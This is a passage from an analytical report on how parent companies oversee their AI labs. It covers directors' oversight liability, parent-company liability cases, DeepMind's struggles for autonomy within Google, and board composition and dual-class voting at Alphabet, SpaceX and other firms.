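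In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers decided what to tell the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash the board treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. The judge, who had to accept these allegations as true at that stage, allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, before any court decided whether they were liable.

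It is uncertain how far these cases apply to AI labs. They involved products central to the company, since Blue Bell sold little besides ice cream and Boeing depended on airliners. A claimant could argue that model safety is central to SpaceX too, since AI is one of its three business segments. That argument would be harder against Amazon, a retailer and cloud company that also trains models. Marchand and Caremark also involved violations of existing law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was vital to the business, but the directors had neither broken a law nor acted in bad faith. A board that ignored a dangerous but lawful model might avoid liability for the same reason, so new AI statutes could affect directors' liability even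 if they never mention directors.

An assessor can draw a fairly precise minimum from the cases. The parent's board should have a committee with model safety in its written remit, a schedule for discussing safety, and a rule on which incidents managers must report. Minutes would show whether any of this happens. This is a low bar, because a board could read every report carefully, approve every launch, and still meet it.

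All of this is Delaware law, and SpaceX is a Texas company. Texas has not adopted the Delaware standard in the same form, although the principle of monitoring central risks survives there in the view of The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability and insurance. A 2025 Texas statute, Senate Bill 29, protects the directors of listed companies unless a claimant proves serious wrongdoing such as fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. It also lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for shareholders who want to sue on its behalf. The February merger with xAI valued the group at about $1.25 trillion, so a 3% minimum would have required claimants to hold about $37.5 billion of shares.

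Nevada likewise limits directors' personal liability to intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law. It also requires only that a controlling shareholder not use undue influence to make a director or officer breach their duty in a way that gives the shareholder a special benefit. This differs greatly from Delaware law in disputes about self-dealing, where a Delaware court may examine whether the price and the process were fair. The difference is smaller for oversight, because a Delaware claimant also has to prove bad faith. Delaware's oversight duty has probably seldom worried directors, but moving a parent to Nevada would make a *Marchand* claim harder to bring.

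### The liability dilemma

If close control of a lab makes its parent company liable for harm the lab causes, the parent's lawyers may advise it to supervise the lab less, and its directors then learn less about the lab. This argument assumes that useful oversight needs close control, that close control creates liability, and that supervising less avoids it.

In the main American case, CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, owned a company called Ott, whose Michigan plant polluted soil and water. The US government wanted CPC to pay for the clean-up. In its 1998 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court started from the general rule that a parent is not liable for what its subsidiary does. Courts make an exception if someone has misused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. Otherwise a parent is liable only for its own acts, which do not include controlling the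 subsidiary. The question was whether CPC itself had run the plant, particularly the work connected with pollution.

*Bestfoods* supports the idea that distance protects a parent from liability, but gives much less support to the idea that oversight creates liability. The court accepted that a parent may monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable. Directors may sit on both boards, and courts normally presume that they act for the subsidiary when they do its business. The parent, CPC, was at risk because Williams, who worked only for CPC, issued instructions on how the subsidiary should answer environmental regulators. The court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine his role.

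By analogy with *Bestfoods*, a parent could receive a lab's test results, approve its computing budget and impose a safety policy without much added risk of liability. A parent employee who held no post at the lab but personally directed its safety tests would be more like Williams. The analogy is loose because *Bestfoods* concerns a hazardous waste statute, and a person harmed by a model would sue under other rules.

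English law has moved further towards holding parents responsible. In *Chandler v Cape*, a former employee of a subsidiary that no longer existed won damages from its parent company for an asbestos disease. According to *When a parent company may be liable in negligence*, by McKenna, Weir and Ganapathy, the ruling established that a parent can be liable for a subsidiary's safety failings even though the two remain legally separate.

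In 2019 the UK Supreme Court considered a claim by about 1,826 Zambian villagers, who alleged that a copper mine had polluted their water. They sued the mine's owner and its British parent, Vedanta. The issue, according to the court's press summary, *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* (2019), was whether English courts could hear the claim. The judges decided that they could, because it was arguable that Vedanta had intervened enough in running the mine to owe the villagers a duty of care. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page on the case, the companies later settled, so no court decided whether Vedanta was liable.

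The reasoning still matters for a parent that publishes safety policies. According to *When may a parent company be liable*, by the law firm Ashfords, a parent might become responsible if it issues group guidelines that contain systematic errors, takes steps to make its subsidiaries follow its policies, or tells the public that it supervises a subsidiary and then fails to do so. In that last situation, keeping its distance from the subsidiary doesn't protect the parent, because the claim is based on its failure to act. In the Vedanta case, the judges relied heavily on the company's own published statements about its environmental supervision.

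The Supreme Court confirmed this approach in 2021 in *Okpabi v Shell*, the Nigerian case that revealed Shell's reporting lines. ESCR-Net's *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v. Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* explains that the parent's control is only a starting point, and that what counts is how far the parent took over or shared the management of the activity. The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day, stress how much such cases depend on disclosure of internal documents, which could lead a parent's lawyers to conclude, unhelpfully, that it should write less down.

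The cases support the dilemma only in part. Oversight requires information and the power to stop something, and a parent can have both without running the lab every day. The risk of liability grows if the parent intervenes often and in detail. Keeping its distance protects a parent fairly well under *Bestfoods*, but may not in England if the parent has publicly claimed to be in charge. The safest course for a cautious English parent would be to make no public commitments about the lab and leave it unsupervised. Robert McCorquodale, a barrister who represented two organisations that intervened in the Vedanta case, warns in *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (Cambridge University Press, 2019) that companies may avoid setting group-wide standards to avoid owing a duty of care. He presents this as a possibility and gives no example of a company that has done it.

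The way AI groups are organised is some evidence that the dilemma is not very important. If fear of liability determined their structure, they would probably put their labs in separate subsidiaries and leave them alone. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba instead run theirs as teams or divisions. A company is legally responsible for its divisions because they are part of it, so Meta gains no legal protection by leaving its lab alone. These companies seem to value close control more than the protection they give up. The dilemma could still affect Alphabet, which is legally the parent of Google, and SpaceX, which holds xAI through a subsidiary.

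### Whether a parent adds a check or removes one

A lab that joins a group gains new overseers. A large listed parent usually has internal auditors, and it must publish accounts and describe its main risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. A parent with a profitable business and a well-known name also has far more to lose from a disaster than a small independent lab, provided that the law or public opinion connects the disaster to the parent. McKenna and his co-authors point out that an injured person may find that a subsidiary has closed down or lacks insurance. Much the same is true of a small independent lab, which cannot pay out more than it has.

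Insurers may also add some pressure. The D&O Diary suggests that insurers of SpaceX's directors could charge more to cover AI risks, or limit or exclude that coverage, unless the company's records show credible oversight. Once in place, however, insurance softens the consequences for directors, as it did at Boeing.

Each of these checks weakens as the group grows. Auditors may spend their time on finance. Securities law requires companies to disclose what would matter to an investor in the whole group, so an incident that would dominate an independent lab's annual report might be too small to mention at Alphabet. A famous name can also give a company a reason for secrecy. The parent's board must divide its time among all the group's businesses.

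The usual argument that a parent company makes things worse is that it brings commercial pressure. Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Pentagon agreement both fit this argument. In each case, the company that wanted the business could also decide to go ahead, while people who understood the model could only advise.

A parent company's pressure on its lab to release products should be compared with the pressure on a free-standing lab, which may be just as strong. According to Helen Toner, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board. A lab that depends on its next round of funding may be less able to afford a delay than one whose parent earns billions from advertising. That parent will probably allow a delay if the lab's product is a sideline, but probably won't if the parent believes its main business depends on winning the AI race.

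The parent's safety checks also tend to come late, so it is more likely to punish a bad release than to prevent one. Lawsuits and investors' anger follow a disaster, and auditors often examine decisions already made, but the pressure to ship comes before the release. A parent can correct this by having its auditors review safety tests before a launch and by giving someone outside the product business the power to delay it.

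How much independent oversight a lab loses by becoming a division of its parent company depends on how much it had before. Elon Musk already controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI, so xAI probably lost little. SpaceX's later share sale brought public filings and outside investors. A lab whose own directors could refuse its owner's demands would have more to lose.

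## Google DeepMind: an attempt at autonomy inside a group

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 and spent much of the next seven years negotiating for limits on what Google could do with their technology. They obtained a contract, an ethics board and a good deal of freedom in practice. Google ended the talks in 2021, merged the lab with its own research team in 2023, and in 2026 put it under an executive who reports directly to Google's chief executive. Much of the early history comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, because the agreements are private.

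### The sale and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Google later bought the company for about $600 million. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said that to his knowledge Google's offer was not the best financially. He was not privy to the negotiations, but he believed DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised a neutral board to oversee ethics and safety, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017).

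A contract apparently backed the promise. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. His source, a person familiar with the deal, said the agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board, so Google could not take it over on its own. A second source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

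If this account is right, the Ethics Board could have stopped Google from using an AGI system. But it had no evident power over anything short of AGI, and outsiders do not know how the agreement defined the term. Google's full ownership of DeepMind was a larger weakness, because a parent can usually escape a contract with its own subsidiary by appointing directors who will agree to end it. The founders could have blocked this if they had signed the contract personally and it required their consent to any change. Hodson's source thought DeepMind had solid legal backing, which suggests some protection of this kind, but there is no public evidence of it. For any similar agreement, an assessor should ask who outside the parent's control can go to court if the parent breaks it. If no one can, the parent can end the board's authority to stop a system whenever it chooses.

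Hassabis said in January 2016 that the ethics board had convened and was mainly educating its members. He called it an internal board and said that nothing major had happened to announce. A year later DeepMind still refused to tell the Guardian who the members were or what they discussed. A spokesperson said that outside experts needed time to get up to speed. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book on the dangers of highly capable AI, defended the silence, saying that the board dealt with long-term questions and should put quality before speed.

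Bostrom's defence is reasonable for a board that was preparing for a technology nobody had built, but it does not explain why the members' names had to be secret. Without the names, the public could not hold the members to account or judge their independence. If Hodson's second source is right, at least three members were reviewing their own company.

Hassabis probably restrained Google more than the board did. Hodson writes that many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to the parent company, and Google did not want them to leave for Facebook or Apple. Around 2019 Hassabis reportedly turned down a joint venture with OpenAI. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who was then Alphabet's chief executive, was also sympathetic to him. But this kind of power depends on particular people staying in their jobs, and Sundar Pichai replaced Page at the end of 2019.

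### The health panel

Oversight of DeepMind's health business was much more open. The business developed an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition was getting worse. Its leader, Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, set up an Independent Review Panel in 2016. The panel's members included the editor of the Lancet, a medical journal. Suleyman told the Guardian that members would have no contract, receive no pay and be free to speak publicly. The panel was to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement.

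The panel was therefore fairly independent and could publish what it learned, but it could not stop anything. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he suspected the panel was for show. They said Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, a board member who does not work for the company. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that its freedom to speak made it more radical than Bracken had expected, since company directors have to keep what they learn confidential.

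In November 2018 Google announced a new health division and, five days later, said the division would absorb DeepMind Health. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that the hospitals' contracts had not moved to Google, would move only with the hospitals' consent, and still limited how the data could be used. A few months later the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was disbanding the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health's work, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* (2019).

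According to DeepMind, the hospitals had the most secure power to stop Google, because each could refuse to transfer its contract. The panel's members knew more about the product than many hospital managers did, but Google could end their role without asking them.

Google treated its own outside council in much the same way. It created the eight-member council to meet four times in 2019 and consider matters such as military uses of AI, then cancelled it little more than a week later after controversy over several members (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). The council might have accomplished little anyway, but a safety overseer that a company can dismiss within days of a public row is unlikely to survive a costly disagreement with it.

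### Project Mario and the board of nine

DeepMind's leaders had meanwhile been negotiating for a new legal structure, in talks that became known as Project Mario. According to Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Hassabis, one proposal was for a nine-member board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members.

If such a board had decided by simple majority, a motion would have needed five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a dispute without persuading at least two of the independents. But if Alphabet could pick two of the independents, it might in effect have had five votes. DeepMind's three members would presumably also have worked for the group, so Alphabet would have had some influence over their pay and careers.

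Alphabet's ownership would have been a problem for this board too. A British company can entrench a rule in its articles of association so that an ordinary vote of shareholders cannot change it. But section 22 of the Companies Act 2006 lets the shareholders change the rule if they all agree, and a sole shareholder can do this alone. Alphabet could therefore have accepted the board of nine and later abolished it, unless someone else held a share or a contractual right to object.

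This may be why the founders were interested in a different kind of company. One idea they pursued was a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. If Alphabet had been one of several members, it would have needed the others' support to change the company's rules.

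Google called off the talks on a more autonomous structure, and Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort was over. Google objected that the nonprofit idea made no sense when it had put so much money into the lab, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), an article from The Verge on the same Journal report. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone. DeepMind told The Verge in a statement that it had explored different structures within the group over the years and continued to have "operational autonomy".

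Google's objection was normal for an owner. Alphabet's directors would have struggled to explain to shareholders why the company should keep paying for a lab it no longer controlled. The objection would be weaker if Alphabet kept the profits and made most decisions, but an outside body could veto a few especially dangerous uses of the lab's technology. It is unclear whether the two sides ever discussed such a limited arrangement.

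The long negotiations also cast some doubt on the strength of the 2014 agreement. If it had given the founders secure control over any future AGI, they would have had less reason to spend years asking for a new structure, although they may also have wanted protection for their other research.

Hassabis told staff on the same call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's report, identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. The council is probably better able to stop a project than the old ethics board was, because its members run much of the company. But they are also more likely to be responsible for the revenue that a stopped project would have earned.

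### The merger with Google Brain

Google declared a "code red" after the launch of ChatGPT because it feared for its search business. In April 2023 it combined DeepMind with Google Brain, a research team within Google, to speed up its progress in AI (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis became chief executive of the new Google DeepMind and reported to Pichai.

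The merger increased Hassabis's responsibilities and reduced the lab's freedom. He now ran the team that made Google's main AI models, so he could delay a Gemini release in a way that the head of a separate research company could not. But any delay now affected Google's products directly, so Pichai had much more reason to intervene. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*, relaying reporting by The Information, cites insiders who said Hassabis was "deeply frustrated" with the merger and the focus on commercial work, and had considered leaving before the merger took place. He reportedly also reorganised parts of the lab to give pure research more weight. He could make such changes inside the lab, but his strongest means of resisting Google was still to resign.

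In 2025 Pichai made Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect as well, to get the lab's models into Google's products faster. Kavukcuoglu reported directly to Pichai in the new post but still reported to Hassabis as technology chief, according to a memo that Reuters saw. The arrangement weakened Hassabis's position, but it may have improved the parent's oversight in one respect. Pichai could now hear about the models from someone who understood them, without going through Hassabis. Whether he heard about safety problems or mainly about release dates would have depended on what he asked.

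### The councils inside Google

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, when a model comes close to a dangerous capability, a governance body must review and approve a response plan. Examples of such bodies in the framework are the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model reaches one of the specified capability levels, the lab may make it generally available only after the appropriate body has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A September 2025 revision extended these reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company.

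The Responsibility and Safety Council assesses research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules for its AI work. The lab's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility chaired it in 2024. The AGI Safety Council, which Legg led, deals with extreme risks and periodically reviews how the lab is carrying out the framework. The Trust and Compliance Council belongs to Google as a whole, so it is the only one of the three outside the lab's management.

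On paper this is authority to stop certain releases, which is more than the health panel had. But the framework does not specify which council decides about a particular model, or what happens if two councils disagree or if Pichai disagrees with both. To answer the Future of Life Institute's question about who can halt a deployment independently of the executives, Google would have to name the person and give an example of a release that a council delayed or changed.

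A model can be late for reasons other than safety. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates in 2026, but three of the lab's engineers told Nolan that this happened because Google had not given coding abilities enough priority. An assessor would need the councils' minutes, or at least their dates and decisions, to tell a safety delay from a technical one.

### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon agreement

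In 2018, after a backlash over a military contract called Project Maven, Google promised in its AI Principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed this promise in February 2025. Hassabis, the lab's head, was one of the two executives who announced the new principles, so he cannot have been just a bystander, whatever he argued in private. The removal also gave the lab's internal review council, which assesses projects against the principles, one less reason to refuse a weapons project, and Google did not have to overrule the council or change its members to do this.

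Google signed the Pentagon agreement fourteen months later, in April 2026. The employees who signed the open letter to Pichai were concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The contract contained some restrictions, but Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, dismissed them as "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, the safety researcher who left in June, was one of several employees who said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

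Google's staff challenged the agreement but could not stop it. It is unclear how much DeepMind's position inside a group explains this, because OpenAI, which has no commercial parent, signed a similar agreement, as did xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic, which is free-standing, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. A free-standing lab can therefore refuse a contract that its managers dislike, but it bears all the consequences, and OpenAI's agreement suggests that many such labs would sign. Google's ownership moved the decision out of the lab, so DeepMind's managers would have had to persuade Pichai first if they had wanted to refuse.

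DeepMind employees in London sought another source of power through a union drive, which Nolan writes is the first formal attempt at a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides have disagreed about which staff the union would represent. Even a successful drive might not give staff much say over military contracts, because British law can force an employer to bargain with a union only over pay, hours and holidays. To gain a say over anything else, staff would need Google to agree or would have to put pressure on it, for instance by threatening to leave together.

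### August 2026

When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, he wrote in a memo that he was handing over day-to-day operations to have "time and space to focus on the big picture" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could work full-time on shaping the future of AGI (The Free Press Journal, *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*). In his own memo, Kavukcuoglu put the Gemini roadmap first and called for "absolute intention and velocity", but he also wrote that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed.

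Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a small step in a gradual trend, and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to Mountain View and said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

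In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, a column for The Information, Peers argues that the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. His view fits the second reporting line of 2025. If he is right, the lab had already lost much of its separation, and the reorganisation made that official. An assessor who relied on titles would have dated the change about a year too late.

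Even if the lab keeps its autonomy in research, as Google has said it does, Google could still decide which models to ship, to whom and when. Later in August, Fortune (2026) reported that the lab had become more tightly organised around improving and commercialising Gemini, and that some researchers thought this was displacing open-ended science. Its sources were current and former staff, some of whom may have been unhappy for other reasons.

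In his new position as chair, Hassabis still advises Kavukcuoglu and the research teams, so he should be able to learn about a serious problem. He may be more independent than before, because he no longer has to deliver the next Gemini model. But Kavukcuoglu does not report to him, and Google has announced no power for him to halt training or a release. He can raise objections with Pichai, but Pichai can ignore them. Google could give him real oversight power by letting him order a temporary halt until Alphabet's board had considered the matter, and by promising that only the board could remove him.

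### The case for integration

Integration may have improved oversight of the lab, because the earlier arrangements gave its founders considerable unchecked power. If Hodson's sources are right, a secret board that included all three founders would have controlled the most powerful technology DeepMind ever built. Alphabet's shareholders could not have voted on the board's members, and regulators might not have known whom to contact. Under its own nonprofit board, DeepMind might have refused a military contract, but it might also have hidden a failed safety test from everyone, including its former parent.

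Autonomy also did not prevent problems with patient data in DeepMind's health business. Britain's information commissioner found that one of its partner hospitals had broken the law in handling the data. The hospital was legally at fault, but DeepMind was the partner that needed the data. A large company with experienced privacy lawyers might have spotted the problem earlier, though Google's privacy record gives little reason to be confident that it would have.

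As part of Google, the lab comes under the audit, disclosure and monitoring duties of a listed company. The merger of Brain and DeepMind brought research and product development under one management, so a single safety framework can cover a model from training to release. When the two labs were separate, both could more easily have missed a risk.

These advantages apply mainly to problems that could cost Alphabet money or put it in breach of the law. The Pentagon agreement was lawful and brought in business, so an auditor would have had little reason to object to it. Jeff Dean, the lab's former chief scientist, gave a related reason for leaving in August to start a public benefit corporation, in which Google will invest. He told the New York Times that he and his colleagues might make decisions there that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

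Alphabet could fill this gap without making the lab independent again. It could keep Kavukcuoglu's reporting line and give one of the existing councils a majority of outside members, a published right to delay a release, and direct access to Alphabet's directors. Much would still depend on those directors and on the founders, who hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.

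## Board composition and controlling shareholders

Alphabet has a fairly conventional board for a large American company. Seven of its ten directors are independent, its chair does not work for the company, and it set up a risk committee in October 2025. But Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, also sit on the board and together hold just over half of the votes, so they could replace the other eight directors at an annual meeting. An assessor who looked only at the directors' qualifications would miss the founders' control. Looking only at the votes isn't enough either, because Alphabet and SpaceX differ little in that respect even though SpaceX's board is much weaker.

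### What assessors count

Most of the evidence comes from the proxy statement, which a listed American company sends its shareholders before the annual meeting. It names the directors, describes their careers, and lists the board's committees with the number of times each one met. Assessors commonly look for six features:

- the share of independent directors, who have no employment, business or family tie that would compromise their judgement of management;
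- directors' technical and safety expertise;
- a committee with AI risk in its charter, which is its written remit;
- how often the board and its committees meet;
- whether the chair is also the chief executive;
- directors' other ties, such as friendships, shared investments and jobs at related companies.

Technical expertise is different from safety expertise. A director with a computer science degree can follow a briefing on a model's test results, while one who has run safety for an airline will know how warnings get lost on their way up a company, even if they know nothing about neural networks. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) sorts directors' skills into technology, finance, global business, nonprofit boards and leadership, with no category for safety. The board is well supplied with technical expertise. Besides the founders, it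 includes R. Martin Chávez, who has a master's degree in computer science, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who uses AI to design enzymes.

Stock exchanges count fewer ties against a director's independence than most people would. Under the rules of Nasdaq, where all five companies compared below are listed, a director is not independent if, in the past three years, the company has employed them or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months for work other than serving on the board. Similar limits apply to close relatives and to executives of firms that do a lot of business with the company. The board must also decide that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement, but no fixed rule covers friendship, long service or investments in the same ventures.

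Alphabet's seven independent directors had served for an average of about 15 years by 2026. Two of them were early backers of Google: K. Ram Shriram, who joined the board in 1998, and John Doerr, who joined in 1999. They may know the company better than most of its executives, but they may also find it hard to oppose founders they have supported for more than 25 years. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* set no term limits for directors, on the grounds that directors gain insight over time.

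A director can also have ties to another AI company. Reid Hoffman was on Microsoft's board in 2024 when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up he had co-founded with Mustafa Suleyman. Such ties can give a board useful knowledge, but the director should not vote on deals with that company.

### The exemption for controlled companies

A listed company normally needs a majority of independent directors, and independent directors must decide executives' pay and board nominations. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from these rules, meaning companies where a single person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The reasoning is that a majority owner could replace the directors anyway and has its own money at stake. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, whose members must all be independent.

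SpaceX uses the exemption. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, wrote to the company to object (CII, 2026). The council also criticised SpaceX for giving some shares extra votes with no end date, when a growing number of companies with such shares let the extra votes lapse after a set time unless shareholders renew them.

Meta also qualifies, but most of its directors have been independent. Alphabet's guidelines commit it to an independent majority. These restraints are at least partly voluntary, because the shareholders who hold most of the votes at each company could change the board's members.

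### Five boards compared

| Parent company | Chair and chief executive | Independent directors | Where AI risk belongs on the board | Who holds the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (2026) | John Hennessy; Sundar Pichai | 7 of 10 | Full board and three committees | Page and Brin, just over half together |
| Meta (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg holds both posts | A majority | Mainly the Audit and Risk Oversight Committee | Zuckerberg, about 60% |
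| SpaceX (2026) | Elon Musk holds both posts | Exempt from the majority rule | No committee dedicated to AI | Musk, about 82% |
| Microsoft (2025) | Satya Nadella holds both posts | A large majority | Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee | Widely spread |
| Amazon (2025) | Jeff Bezos, the founder; Andy Jassy | A majority | Full board, with parts divided among committees | Widely spread; Bezos has roughly a tenth |

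The Alphabet and SpaceX rows use 2026 filings. The figure for Zuckerberg's votes comes from *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026), which puts his ownership of Meta at only about 13%. The other entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe 2025 and are worth checking against each company's latest proxy statement.

Alphabet has changed how its board oversees AI several times. Alphabet (2024) reports that in 2024 the board received regular updates on AI from senior managers and from what was then the Audit and Compliance Committee. The board then split that committee's work in two. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors, complains that this change removed explicit oversight of human and civil rights from the charter (ICCR, 2026). It also reports that Alphabet has since said for the first time that the full board and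 the committees for audit, risk and compensation are responsible for AI risk.

With so many bodies responsible, each could assume that another is asking the hard questions. The new Risk and Compliance Committee seems the natural body to oversee model safety because its remit covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, although its charter, published on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page, does not mention AI. The committee can investigate any matter it considers necessary, with full access to the company's records, facilities and staff. It can hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense, and risk managers may approach it directly. These powers equip it well to investigate, but it has no stated power to halt a model, so it would have to take its concerns to the full board.

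The risk committee's members also have little spare time. Its only members, Roger Ferguson, Chávez and Robin Washington, also make up the Audit Committee, which met thirteen times in 2025. Ferguson chairs both. Washington also chairs the compensation committee and works full-time as president of Salesforce. The risk committee existed for only about ten weeks of 2025 and met once that year, but its charter requires at least four meetings a year. Quarterly meetings are enough to check whether a safety process works, but probably not to review every important release.

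Information about Google DeepMind's models may reach the board through Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer and corporate secretary. He co-chairs Google's Trust and Compliance Council, so the council can reach the directors through him. As a senior executive, he could also influence which of the council's disagreements they hear about.

SpaceX's board is harder to describe because its membership changed around the share sale. Wang reported nine directors for Reuters in April, while the June prospectus listed eight. According to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*, the directors included the investors Antonio Gracias, Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek, and Ira Ehrenpreis, who is also on Tesla's board. Another was Donald Harrison, an executive at Google, which competes with xAI. Harrison's experience could help him question what managers say about Grok, but they would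 have a commercial reason not to show him the details.

In June, days after the share sale, SpaceX added Roelof Botha as an independent director and a member of the audit committee. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026) reports that he was chief financial officer of PayPal when Musk ran it, and has worked since 2003 at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested in SpaceX. He can count as independent under the rules because he has not worked for SpaceX, and holding shares does not disqualify a director. An assessor judging whether he would oppose Musk should record these ties as well as his independent status.

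Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so their shareholders could in principle vote out a negligent board. Microsoft puts a named committee in charge of its responsible AI work, which makes it easier to know whom to ask about it. Amazon appointed Andrew Ng, a well-known machine learning researcher, as a director in 2024. But both companies have large businesses besides their models, and neither the committee nor Ng's appointment shows how often directors discuss a particular release.

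### How a minority of the shares can elect the board

Under a dual-class structure, some shares carry more votes than others. At SpaceX, a Class A share has one vote and a Class B share has ten. In a company with this ratio, someone who owned all the Class B shares would have a majority of the votes if those shares made up just over one eleventh (about 9.1%) of all shares. For example, if 101 of 1,100 shares were Class B, they would carry 1,010 votes and the Class A shares 999, so the Class B owner could choose every director.

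Musk owned far more than the minimum. investingLive (2026) reports from the prospectus that before the share sale he held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes. These figures also imply how large the two classes were. For every 100 Class A shares there must have been about 86 Class B shares, and the calculation then runs as follows:

1. Musk owned about 12 of the 100 Class A shares and 80 of the 86 Class B shares, or 92 of 186 shares, which is just under half.
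2. His Class A shares gave him 12 votes and his Class B shares gave him about 802, a total of 814.
3. All the shares together carried about 957 votes, so he had 85% of them.

Musk could sell most of this holding and still control the board. Class B shares generally lose their extra votes when their owner transfers them, so each sale would also reduce the total number of votes. If he sold all his Class A shares and about three quarters of his Class B shares, he would own about 11.5% of the company but still have half of the votes, and with one more share he could elect the whole board. The share offering changed the exact figures but not the general result. According to SpaceX, it left him with about 82.4% of the votes at the offer price.

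SpaceX also lets Class B shareholders elect a majority of the directors by themselves, while all shareholders vote together on the rest. If Musk lost his overall majority, he could still choose most of the board as long as he held most of the Class B votes. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chair or director. Overseers of large investment funds observed in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he could therefore lose these posts only by voting for his own removal.

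Concentrated voting power can also help oversight. Musk could halt a dangerous training run without persuading any other shareholder, and Page and Brin could back a cautious lab head against investors who wanted faster releases. A founder may care more about a company's distant future than a fund manager who reports results every quarter. But nobody can overrule a controlling shareholder who makes a mistake. Alphabet is somewhat better protected, because Page and Brin have a majority only if they vote together, and neither is chief executive.

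### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

Musk controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, so SpaceX restated its accounts to include xAI's earlier results, as accounting rules require for a merger of companies under common control. An ordinary buyer would have bargained over the price and might have walked away. With Musk on both sides, other directors and shareholders would have had to do the bargaining.

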